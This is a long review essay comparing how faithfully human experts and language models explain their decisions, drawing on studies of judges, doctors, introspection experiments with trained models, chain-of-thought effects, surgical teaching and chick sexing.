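A rationale that is unfaithful today may become faithful later. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people who give a reason also commit themselves to thinking and acting in line with it. Suppose an employer says they rejected a job applicant for lack of experience, but later seems to ignore experience in other decisions. Colleagues will complain that the employer is inconsistent. To avoid such criticism, people start to let their stated reasons influence their decisions, which makes them more predictable. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Some of Cushman's commentators likewise thought that rationalization is useful mainly because it makes people predictable partners.

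Peters supports this with later experiments on choice blindness. In one, people explained why they had chosen a face that they had not in fact chosen. When they saw the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had supported. Many did not notice, and the change in their attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

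The participants were not experts making decisions in their own field. The results also show people sticking to a choice, which is easier than sticking to a reason. For example, someone may pick the same face twice without having started to care about earrings.

Peters also argues that people rarely accuse one another of inconsistency, which suggests that most of them do act in line with the reasons they give. But this kind of inconsistency is hard to notice. The family doctors in the prescribing study must have explained many prescriptions over the years, yet the weights they stated still differed from those in their decisions, and detecting the difference took 130 cases and a regression.

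Peters also argues that doctors first learn explicit reasons and professional norms, which become quick intuitions with practice. An experienced doctor may have forgotten the original reasons but still decide in line with them. If so, the textbook reason may be a good account of how to learn to decide that way, even if it poorly describes how the doctor made a particular decision. Peters acknowledges that people can absorb stereotypes in the same way.

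#### Whether a model can commit itself

Peters uses this argument against the claim that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. In the AI systems Peters describes, one program makes the decision and a separate program explains it. Suppose the first program predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend and relies on ethnicity. The second program might cite age instead, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. That explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, since the second program cannot influence the first. A human official who cited age could at least start to rely on age. Peters worries that people will trust the program's explanations because they expect anyone who gives a reason to stand by it.

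A language model that explains itself does not fit this description, because the same model produces the decision and the explanation, and the explanation becomes part of the text it uses to generate its next answer. What it wrote about one loan applicant can therefore affect how it treats the next applicant in the same conversation. Zaman and Srivastava found this kind of influence within single answers.

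By default, an explanation's influence on the model's later answers ends with the conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 used the same ratio of debt to income to justify opposite loan decisions, neither response was available to the model as it wrote the other. A bank could add the model's past explanations to every new prompt, which would give it a record to be consistent with, as a human loan officer has. The model might follow that record, or it might cite the old reasons while deciding on other grounds.

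Training could make the influence permanent. Guo and colleagues found that training a model on explanations can alter its decisions. In their experiment, however, the explanations usually followed the new behavior, whereas a person who keeps a commitment changes their behavior to fit the explanation. Peters's argument therefore does not rule out commitment in a model that learns from its own explanations, but these results do not demonstrate it.

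#### What a demand for reasons does to a decision

Having to give reasons may change the decision that the reasons are supposed to justify. Legal systems rely on this effect, since judges who must write an opinion are expected to think harder and follow the law more strictly. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, designed four experiments around "hard cases", in which a formal legal rule conflicts with what seems fair. They tested whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from the rule, whether a ruling in one case carries over to the next, and whether giving reasons changes that carryover. Earlier studies had looked at giving reasons as a remedy for bias, and Katz lists writing down the decision among the measures that can reduce it.

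Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, extended the comparison to models. Their six experiments used invented cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Requiring reasons affected the humans' decisions but had little effect on the models'. This fits Peters's claim that giving reasons affects people in a way that it does not affect AI systems. The support is indirect, because being asked for reasons can change a person's decision in one case even if the person forgets those reasons by the next. The models' answers also varied much less than people's to begin with, which may have left less room for a reasons requirement to change them.

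### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues bring a related idea to models' explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* is a position paper and contains no experiments. It describes such explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very "actionable", meaning that they can help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. It proposes three uses, each with its own test:

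| Use | Example | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Translating technical explanations | A model puts the output of another explanation method into plain language | Whether non-experts interpret it correctly and know when to trust or override the system |
| Supporting a decision | A model lists the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor decides | Whether people decide better or faster than without the explanation |
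| Widening a discussion | Several models argue for different positions before a group decides | Whether the group considers more arguments and avoids settling too early |

Herrewijnen and colleagues have reservations about the teaching view. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it. Yet they also want decision-makers to evaluate a model's explanation as an argument, and say that its value does not lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion.

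The two positions are compatible if the need for faithfulness depends on how a rationale is used. A developer looking for a fault in a model acts on a claim about the model, so that claim has to be true. A doctor who reads that a patient's normal temperature counts against an infection can check the temperature and judge the argument, however the model reached its answer.

The doctor can do this only because of years of medical training. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Their tests for decision support measure how well people decide with the explanation in front of them. Someone could do well on such a test and still be unable to handle the next case alone, so a test of teaching would have to assess people without the model.

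### The hidden-cue objection

Suppose a loan officer approves applicants who have lived at the same address for years and refuses everyone else. The officer sincerely believes that repayment records decide these cases and says so to a trainee, who then approves everyone with a clean record and refuses everyone else. Most of the bank's applicants with long-standing addresses also have clean records, so the two nearly always agree. Then the bank sends them both to a new branch near a university, where most applicants have recently moved:

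| Repayment record | Time at address | Officer | Trainee | Applicants at old branch | Applicants at new branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Long | Approves | Approves | 45 | 20 |
| Clean | Short | Refuses | Approves | 5 | 55 |
| Missed payments | Long | Approves | Refuses | 5 | 5 |
| Missed payments | Short | Refuses | Refuses | 45 | 20 |

Suppose first that time at an address perfectly predicts who will repay. The officer is then right about all 100 applicants at each branch. The trainee is right about 90 at the old branch, which looks like successful teaching, but only 40 at the new one, where the stated reason and the real one more often give different answers. Real experts can also rely on cues they do not mention. Chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, may be an example.

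If the repayment record instead predicts repayment perfectly and time at an address has no bearing on it, the decisions are the same but the scores are reversed. The trainee is right about all 100 applicants at both branches, while the officer is right about 90 at the first and 40 at the second. The unfaithful rationale has kept the trainee from learning the officer's bias. The legal practitioners' unmentioned sympathy for hikers is a hidden cue of this kind, as long as it has not also distorted the rule they state.

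Most real cues fall between these extremes. The objection holds to the extent that the hidden cue improves predictions beyond what the stated cues provide. If time at an address predicts repayment only because people with long-standing addresses tend to have clean records, a trainee who looks at the record loses no accuracy by ignoring the address. Accuracy is also not the only consideration, since a bank may be right to keep trainees from using an applicant's religion even if it predicted repayment.

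The trainee cannot tell from the officer's explanation which situation applies, and will be slow to learn it from experience at the old branch. If the address is the better guide, five of the 50 applicants the trainee approves will fail to repay, which could look like bad luck. The trainee will also refuse five applicants who would have repaid, and will never find out. If the officer had mentioned the address, the bank could have checked it against its records of past loans and decided whether to teach it.

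## People and models put to the same tests

Most of the experiments described so far tested either people or models, and they scored the accuracy of the stated reasons in different ways. A few researchers have given people and models the same task, or nearly the same one, which makes it easier to compare how well they explain themselves.

### How well people know their own weights

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Afterward, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. In another study,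 participants chose between real movies and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The five studies had 1,144 participants in total, recruited online to match the US population in age, race and gender. They were not experts in housing or film.

The researchers then estimated each person's weights from the choices. Ordinary policy capturing assumes that everyone adds up weighted attributes, but Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute that counts, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers who assumed that everyone used it may have fitted the wrong formula to many people and then blamed the mismatch on poor self-knowledge.

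These are the average correlations between stated and fitted weights, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three heaviest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers who saw the choices | About 0.63 | Not tested | About 0.32 |

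About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, as did 15% of those choosing movies. Someone who always picked the larger home could get a perfect correlation of 1 just by naming size. But the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers left out people who relied on a single attribute. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with 17% expected by chance.

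The observers provide a test of Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their own choices as an outsider would. If the theory is right, an outsider who sees the same choices should explain them equally well. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid a bonus for accurately reporting that person's weights. The observers' reports were less accurate than the participants' own, even though the participants were offered no bonus. For movies, the participants' reports explained about five times as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did.

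This advantage could come from memory rather than introspection. A person may remember from moving house before that they hate traffic, while the observer has no such memory. Morris and colleagues doubt this explanation because participants with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. They accept that neither finding rules it out.

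Specialists did not expect people to do this well. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average. The same specialists were almost exactly right about how many people would correctly report their shortcuts, so they were too pessimistic only about the weights.

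Individuals varied widely around the averages, with some reports nearly perfect and others worse than chance. No trait the researchers measured predicted whose reports would be accurate, including how much insight people believed they had into themselves. If the same is true of experts, a trainee can't find a reliable explainer by asking experts how self-aware they are.

The family doctors in the 1995 prescribing study did much worse on a similar test. They had more cues to weigh, and the researchers modelled their decisions as a weighted sum of all of them, but the kind of decision may matter more. How much traffic bothers a renter is a matter of taste, whereas the doctors may partly have been repeating what their profession teaches when they reported their weights. If so, experts may report their weights less accurately than lay people choosing what they like, despite knowing far more about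 the subject.

Morris and colleagues did not test professional judgment. They also warn that most real choices don't come in tables, and that people may find it harder to notice an attribute's influence when nobody has listed it for them. A loan officer who reads a file and meets the applicant, for example, has no such list.

### Models with planted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy, Adam Morris and colleagues ran the closest equivalent test on language models in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They devised a method of giving a model random preferences by training it on the choices of invented characters, which Atkinson and colleagues later adapted. The training data contained 50 choices by each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo, and the preferences were set by hidden weights from −100 to 100. The model reported these weights in separate conversations, so it couldn't work them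 out by looking back at its choices.

GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, learned the preferences well. The weights in their choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the characters' true weights. Their reports were less accurate but improved with training:

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
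| Planted preferences, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not planted | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

To train self-report, the researchers gave the model the true weights for 50 characters as examples of correct answers, then tested it on the other 50. The improvement carried over to 100 new characters about whom the model had only its own ideas, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers. Some of the gain might come from learning how to use the scale, such as when to give a strongly negative number, rather than from better self-knowledge.

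Plunkett and colleagues also asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, to report weights for the same characters. These reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights, which confirms that nobody could have guessed the planted weights from general knowledge. The original models were guessing at preferences they did not have, so the result does not show that models know nothing about their own weights until someone trains them.

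### Why the figures do not make a ranking

Plunkett and colleagues describe their trained models' scores as close to 0.80, which they give as the highest correlation observed in people, but the two figures were calculated differently. Morris and colleagues worked out a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all 500 attributes, five for each of 100 characters. When Morris and colleagues pooled their own data in a similar way, the relationship was weaker, at 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for movies. On those figures, people look roughly level with the trained models.

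The tasks differed too much for that to be conclusive. Many people made their task easier by using a single attribute, whereas the models had to report five random weights. People described tastes that they may have had for years, while the models described preferences that the researchers had just given them to apply on behalf of someone else. The models' best scores also came after training on correct answers, which the human participants did not get. It would be fairer to compare people with the untrained models, which scored 0.40 to 0.54, and people did better than that.

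The model experiment also lacked an equivalent of the human observers. An outsider who saw the models' choices could have estimated the weights by regression, as the researchers did. The accurate reports therefore show that a model can describe its preferences, but not that its descriptions reveal more than an outsider could find out. Testing that requires other experiments, such as Guo and colleagues' comparison of a model with its copy.

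Any comparison of this kind also requires stable fitted weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined how people judge AI responses. The researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately for each half. The two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.02, while the reasons people gave were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. If someone's stated reasons don't match weights this unstable, we learn nothing about that person's self-knowledge. The repetitive tables of homes are artificial, but they let researchers measure each person's weights well enough to check what that person reports.

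### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of 2026. On smaller models that researchers can download and train, success depends heavily on the details of training. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 training set-ups on two sizes of Google's Gemma-4. In some runs, the larger, 31-billion-parameter version learned to choose well, and the weights it reported had a correlation of at least 0.8 with those it used. In every other run where a model learned to choose that well, the correlation was 0.3 or less.

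Written reasoning may help models report their preferences accurately. Early in its training, Qwen3-32B gave inaccurate reports when it had to answer at once, but comparatively accurate ones when Atkinson and colleagues let it reason first. This was a single training run. The model may also have worked out its preference weights by imagining a few choices, inferring them much as an observer would.

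Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard, counting a report as introspection only if the model uses information that is not available from the input and also represents its own internal states as such. In a well-known type of experiment where models predict labels based on their own internal activity, they found that simple classifiers could do as well from the input alone. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against this problem but note, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the models may have stored facts about their preferences instead of observing a decision as they made it. Stored facts could be right about a model's general policy but wrong about a particular decision.

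Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked about individual decisions without planting any preferences. They gave four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. The model chose an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

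A formula fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80% of new ones, so the models were choosing systematically. But the models named the attribute that was most influential according to the formula only 61% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policies. Reasoning raised the rate for both GPT-5 models and Qwen3-14B on every topic. Ministral, the fourth family, scored lower in its reasoning version, which was a separately trained model.

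Even 61% is less impressive than it seems, because the chosen option was often better on only one or two attributes. A model could therefore often name the right attribute by picking any that favored that option. If low, medium and high ratings were equally common, picking this way would produce a match in very roughly half of cases.

Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in new conversations, to score how decisive each attribute was without choosing an option. The highest-scoring attribute matched the formula's top attribute 61% of the time, the same rate as when the models had just made the choice. Morris and colleagues found that people who had made a choice knew more about it than observers did. These models showed no such advantage, but the comparison is imperfect because the model giving the scores presumably had the same priorities as the model choosing.

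### One appeal and two defendants

The home renters were lay people, but researchers have also used a legal case to compare models with experts. Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A lower court had convicted a general of aiding an allied army's crimes in Bosnia by supplying it with ammunition, fuel and training. The appeal depended on one legal question, whether such help is criminal only if it is specifically directed at the crimes. If so, the general had to go free.

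Each judge received one of two defendants and one of two precedents at random. Both defendants were generals, and their crimes and the help they had given were essentially the same. One was a Serb who later chaired a party called United Serbia and advised the government on Serb victims of "Albanian persecution". The other was a Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and whose lawyers wrote of his deep regret at the bloodshed. One precedent rejected the requirement that help be specifically directed, while the other included it in a definition of aiding and abetting. The study's *Online Appendix* reproduces the materials.

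The defendants' later careers and expressions of regret had no bearing on their guilt, but the rates at which the judges upheld their convictions differed by 45 percentage points. The precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

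The judges' reasons thus left out something that affected their decisions and discussed something that apparently did not. Each judge saw only one defendant, so we can't tell which judges would have decided differently with the other. Chance aside, the 45-point gap means that at least 45% would have, but the rest may have explained their decisions accurately. With about 16 judges per defendant, the gap amounts to only about seven votes, so it is imprecise. The experiment also can't separate confabulation from concealment, because a judge who knew that the defendant's character had mattered would have had a strong reason to leave it out.

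In one version of the materials, the prosecution's brief mistakenly said that the precedent "required" specific direction instead of "rejected" it, which could have weakened the precedent's effect. The *Online Appendix* states that, judging by their written reasons, none of the judges were misled. Relying on those reasons is a little awkward because the study's main finding is how much they leave out. But a judge who had misread the precedent would probably have described it wrongly, so the check is reasonable.

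Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The study includes the original American data, so it is not an independent replication. Outside the United States, they added a much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision on exactly the same facts. They also asked every judge to set a prison sentence after reading an example of 10, 25 or 40 years.

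The sympathetic defendant and the example sentence both influenced the judges. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and the published version, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), estimates that it was smaller than either of the other two effects. Computer records of which documents were on screen show that the judges did look at the precedent and typically spent longer on it later in the session. They resembled the doctors who looked up information that barely affected their prescriptions.

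These judges were experts in deciding cases but not in this area of law. In his invitation to the American judges, Spamann said he hoped they would be completely unfamiliar with it. Judges working in their own field might follow precedent more closely. However, Daniel Klerman and Spamann later ran a similar experiment with an ordinary domestic case and again found no strong effect of the law.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and was not swayed by sympathy for the defendant, while the American judges did the opposite. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave Klerman and Spamann's domestic case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time. About half of the judges did. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party in that case, so judges' sympathies do not affect every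 kind of decision.

### Reasons can hide only an influence that exists

GPT-4o's reasons in the war crimes appeal could not have concealed the influence of sympathy for the defendant, because sympathy did not affect its decisions. Its reasons may be no more likely than the judges' to disclose such an influence when one exists.

How often a decision has a hidden cause depends on two things:

share of decisions with a hidden cause = (share that the influence changes) × (share of those in which the reasons omit it)

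The hint experiment measures only the second part, because researchers discard every case in which the hint did not change the answer. The appeal experiment provides a rough estimate of both parts, as does the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions slightly more often:

| Who decided | Possible influence | Decisions changed (minimum estimate) | Reasons that omitted it | Decisions with a hidden cause |
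|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | Defendant's character | 45% | 100% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Defendant's character | About 0 | Not applicable | About 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan applicant's religion | 3.7% | 88% | About 3% |

Both the judges and Claude were very likely to leave the influence out of their explanations when it had affected their decisions. The difference in the last column comes almost entirely from how often the influence affected them. A trainee deciding how far to trust an explanation therefore needs to know which biases the expert or model has in that kind of case and how candid they are in general.

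The table does not show that models' stated reasons leave out less overall. Researchers varied the defendant's character because earlier studies had found that sympathy affects judges, and a test built around a known human weakness will tend to favor a model. Tests that use certain hints, such as a metadata tag containing the answer, will tend to favor people, because a human expert would never see the hint. GPT-4o could also have had some other bias in the war crimes case, perhaps toward whichever argument it read last. The experiment varied only the defendant and the precedent, so it would not have revealed such a bias.

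The absence of one bias is still useful in practice. A law student who reads GPT-4o's reasons in this case can connect them with a decision that did depend on the precedent. The judges' reasons discuss the same precedent, but a student who used them to predict the next judge's decision would be focusing on the wrong factor.

### When putting thoughts into words makes decisions worse

Asking for reasons can change the decision, though all of these comparisons assume it doesn't. In an experiment published in 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who had described a face in words were worse at recognizing it later. The participants were not experts in identifying faces.

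In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers with and without a chain-of-thought on six kinds of task where psychologists had found that thinking in words can make people perform worse. Models also did worse with a chain-of-thought on three of them: recognizing faces, learning categories that have exceptions, and judging whether a string of letters follows the same hidden rules as a set of examples. On the letter strings, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored up to 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did without reasoning.

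On the other three tasks, reasoning did not consistently harm the models. One was to choose the best apartment from a long list of details. People who deliberate may lose track of the details, but a model can refer back to the whole list as it writes. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using human failures to identify where chain-of-thought may fail, but only where people and models face the same limitation.

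In *The Curse of CoT*, Tianshi Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a related result in 16 models that had to work out a rule from examples. The models did better when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, they often wrote down the wrong rule but still gave the right answer, apparently because they had picked up the pattern in the examples without stating it. The models in both studies are old, and newer ones may do better.

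On a task like this, a good decision can come with a rationale that would mislead anyone who followed it. A student who learned the model's written rule for the letter strings would misclassify new strings that the model would get right. The order of the questions also matters. If a trainee asks an expert to explain a judgment before making it, the expert may judge less well than usual, and the trainee will then learn from an explanation of that worse judgment. Asking for the decision first avoids harming the decision, although the explanation may still be a post hoc rationalization.

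## What learners gain from experts' stated reasons

An expert's explanation can be accurate but omit too much for a trainee to do the work. Researchers have measured how much is left out of the explanations given by surgeons, whose trainees traditionally learn by watching them operate and listening to their commentary.

### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Their audience was trainee surgeons with little experience of the procedure. All three surgeons had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then compared the transcripts with a list of 26 essential steps and a list of critical decisions:

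| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Maura Sullivan and colleagues found similar gaps when three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. On average, the experts left out 71% of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge on the researchers' list, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the five decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions.

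These percentages come from six teachers at one university, so they show that good teachers can leave out a great deal, but not how much experts usually omit. The researchers could find no established list of colonoscopy steps, so they made one from interviews with the same three surgeons they then graded against it. Some omitted steps, such as positioning the patient, hardly matter because a trainee in the room can see them happen. Omitted decisions are more serious, because nobody can see a surgeon consider an option and reject it.

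Sullivan and colleagues think surgeons leave out steps because years of practice have made those steps automatic and no longer open to conscious access, as Ericsson and Simon's theory of verbal reports predicts. The family doctors in the prescribing study made the opposite error. When an interviewer went through a list of cues, they claimed to have used more than they had. A trainee who only listens is therefore likely to hear too little, and one who asks whether each detail matters may hear "yes" too often.

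### How cognitive task analysis fills the gaps

Cognitive task analysis is structured interviewing that draws out the steps and decisions experts leave out when they teach. There are more than 100 versions. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, used this one for the emergency airway operation:

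1. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the goal of the operation, the equipment, when to operate and when not to, and every action and decision. For each decision, they asked what conditions would favor each option.
2. They wrote up each interview and sent it to the surgeon to correct.
3. They merged the corrected accounts into one document and sent it to all six surgeons for further revision.
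4. They turned the document into a checklist of actions and decisions.
5. From the checklist, they wrote slides, a script for the instructor and a sheet for students to use while practicing.

Using several experts matters because even a prompted expert leaves things out. In the 2014 study, surgeons described on average 44% of the 46 items on the list when they recalled the operation unaided, and 66% when an interviewer prompted them. The work is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of a colonoscopy took about 30 hours.

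The final document combines several surgeons' accounts, so it does not faithfully report how any one of them operates. A surgeon who answers a prompt may also be working out what one ought to do at that point instead of remembering what they do. Combining accounts may be an advantage for teaching, since the experts correct one another's omissions and idiosyncrasies.

Other interviews start from a single memorable case. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) describes a study in which researchers asked expert nurses how they had recognized early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in newborn babies. The medical literature and training materials did not mention 36% of the cues the nurses reported. These cues, which included poor muscle tone and what the nurses called "sick eyes", were later added to textbooks. The nurses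 were remembering past cases, so some of the cues may have caught their attention without affecting their judgment, but a cue that predicts sepsis is worth teaching even if it didn't affect their judgment.

Militello (2026) reports in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that training based on such interviews has improved both sepsis recognition and patient outcomes. Militello helped develop the interview methods and the training.

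### Trials of the fuller account

Campbell and colleagues tested their materials on 26 medical students and trainee surgeons. All of them had a slide lecture with step-by-step pictures, watched a demonstration on a model, then practiced with guidance and feedback. For 12 of them, the slides, the instructor's script and the practice sheet came from the cognitive task analysis. These 12 averaged 17.75 out of 19 when they performed the operation on a model, compared with 15.14 for the other 14. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the actions and decisions.

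The surgeons who graded the operations did not know which group each learner was in, but the design of the comparison still favored the new materials. The 19 points came from the same checklist that the new materials taught. One of the six interviewed surgeons also taught the group that used the new materials, while the other group had a different instructor.

To combine trials that use different tests, researchers express each result as an effect size. A common one, Hedges's g, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of scores within the groups:

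g ≈ (average with new training − average with usual training) / standard deviation

For Campbell and colleagues' trial, this is (17.75 − 15.14) / 2.42, or about 1.08. A correction for small samples reduces it to 1.05.

Zehnder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013), which combined studies from several fields and found an average g of 0.871 in favor of training based on cognitive task analysis. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with this training would do better than about 81% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the training had no benefit. The meta-analysis included relatively few studies, and the effect varied substantially with the interview method and the setting.

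Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, found even larger effects in trials published up to February 2021. The effect was 1.36 on tests of knowledge and 2.06 on ratings of technical performance, each based on four trials. An effect of 2.06 would put the average learner above 98% of the comparison group. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because the trials were small and, in some, researchers did not check whether the groups were equally skilled beforehand.

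The comparison groups all received some conventional teaching, but its quality varied. In one trial, the comparison group read a technical manual while the other group used an interactive website, so the website's format may explain part of the difference. However, another trial found no difference between a study day and a multimedia program when both drew on cognitive task analysis. Only one study measured effects on patients. Trainees who had learned to insert a central venous catheter from the fuller account caused no complications, while the comparison group caused two. These numbers are too small to show that the training was safer.

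In two trials that enrolled only medical students, the new training did not improve technical performance. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use such detailed instruction. Alternatively, the instruction may have been poorer, since neither trial described how its developers obtained the experts' knowledge.

Together, these trials are good evidence that a fuller account from experts helps people who already have some relevant skill. They do not show that an account is enough by itself, because Campbell and colleagues, for example, gave both groups practice and feedback. They also do not show that learners who do better than a comparison group can operate as well as the surgeons who supplied the account.

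### A one-minute rule for sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, examines a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second, and sorts the chick into one of two trays. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts say they have no idea how they decide in many cases.

In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) found a simple rule for telling male chicks from females. They showed 18 pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered. Comparing the circled areas, they noticed that a bump there bulged outward in males and was flat or hollow in females. Some sexers had described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Carlson agreed with the rule when he saw it in a sketch.

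The researchers then asked 36 students and faculty members with no experience to sort the same 18 pictures. Half of them read a page explaining where to find the bump and what shapes to look for, which took about a minute. Everyone then sorted the pictures again in a different order, without learning which of their answers had been right. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years' experience, also sorted them:

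| Group | Before the rule | After the rule | Estimate for an ordinary batch of chicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the rule | 60.5% | 84% | 89.8% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% (second attempt) | Not reported |
| Professionals | 72% (one attempt) | Not applicable | 84.1% |

The last column adjusts for how common each type of chick is, because the pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types.

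The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals, who are right more than 98% of the time at work. Professionals handling a live chick can press on the bump to see its shape more clearly, which is impossible with a picture. Biederman and Shiffrar considered it very unlikely that their novices could match professionals on live chicks, since the job also requires skilled hands.

After reading the rule, the novices found much the same pictures difficult as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The novices' decisions were therefore much like the professionals', although misleading pictures may account for some of the match. For example, all five professionals got one picture wrong in which a hollow bump looked as if it bulged.

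As with Hoffman's fitted formulas, a rule that reproduces experts' decisions does not necessarily describe how they make them. The professionals said they looked at the bump but also matched chicks to known "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that the simple rule covers most chicks and that sexers recognize rare ones from memory. If so, the rule describes only part of the experts' method, though it is still a very effective first lesson.

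None of the professionals remembered seeing such a diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live chicks, which experts then checked. The professionals estimated that it took about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, at about a million chicks a year. The extra years were worthwhile because mistakes could be expensive. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each chick sorted correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. For every 100 chicks, a sexer would have owed the hatchery $2.60 at 90% accuracy but earned 64 cents at 99%.

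The rule is short because one visible difference is enough to decide most cases. Biederman and Shiffrar acknowledge that other tasks may have no such difference, in which case people have to compare whole examples or several cues at once. Knowing where to look is not enough for a family doctor who has to weigh 13 facts about a patient.

### MYCIN's rules and its students

The medical program MYCIN had the opposite problem, because its rules supported good decisions but were hard to learn from. Stanford researchers built it in the 1970s to diagnose serious infections and choose antibiotics, using rules obtained from doctors. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight.

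In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues had eight outside specialists judge prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis. The judges did not know who had written the prescriptions or that one set came from a program. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for five specialists on Stanford's faculty and 30% for a medical student. MYCIN performed at about the level of the Stanford specialists, though on only ten cases.

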